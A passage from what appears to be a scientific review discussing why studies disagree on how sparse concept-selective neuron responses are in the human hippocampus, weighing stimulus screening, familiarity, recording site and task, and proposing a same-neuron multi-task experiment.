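The choice of pictures also affects the counts. Bausch and colleagues first showed about 100 pictures and kept the four that gave the most selective responses. If each neuron responded to 0.54% of things, four randomly chosen pictures would drive about 2% of the units. They found 19%, though their statistical criterion was also different. Screening makes selective neurons easier to study, but it cannot show how common they are. Such screening does not explain Waydo and colleagues' low estimate, because they also counted units that responded to nothing. Their pictures mostly showed familiar people and things, so the unfamiliar material in the film may explain part of the contrast between the two results.

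Repetition is a weaker explanation. Valdez and colleagues avoided repeated viewing and found broad responses, but Wixted's group tested each old word only once and found sparse ones. Language by itself doesn't make the code dense either. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues found cells that responded selectively to particular nouns while patients read. These cells fired again when a pronoun referred to the noun.

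Yan and Hayden suggest that the hippocampus has a continuum of codes, with isolated pictures favouring dedicated neurons and fast, natural speech favouring polysemantic ones. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe another way a neuron could look selective or broad. They found neurons in the medial temporal lobe that respond to a region of a space of visual features. Such a neuron would respond to one picture in a varied set and to many in a set of similar objects. This explains responses to objects that look alike, but not responses to unrelated words.

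The experiments may also have recorded from different parts of the hippocampus, because scans do not reliably show which part a wire has reached. In rats, about 0.5% of cells are active in the dentate gyrus and up to 2.5% in other parts, according to figures that Wixted and colleagues cited in 2014. Differences of this size could explain some of the variation among the sparse estimates, but not the gap between 0.54% and 26%.

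The most useful experiment would record the same neurons during several tasks. Researchers could find a cell that responds to pictures of an actor, then play the patient a story that mentions the actor several times among hundreds of other nouns. If the cell fires strongly for the actor's name and only weakly for other words, the sparse and dense results describe the same neuron at different thresholds. If it fires as strongly for unrelated words, its selectivity depends on the task. They would have to start with cells that also respond to the spoken name, since Rey and colleagues found such responses for only 45% of the people and things that activated a neuron.
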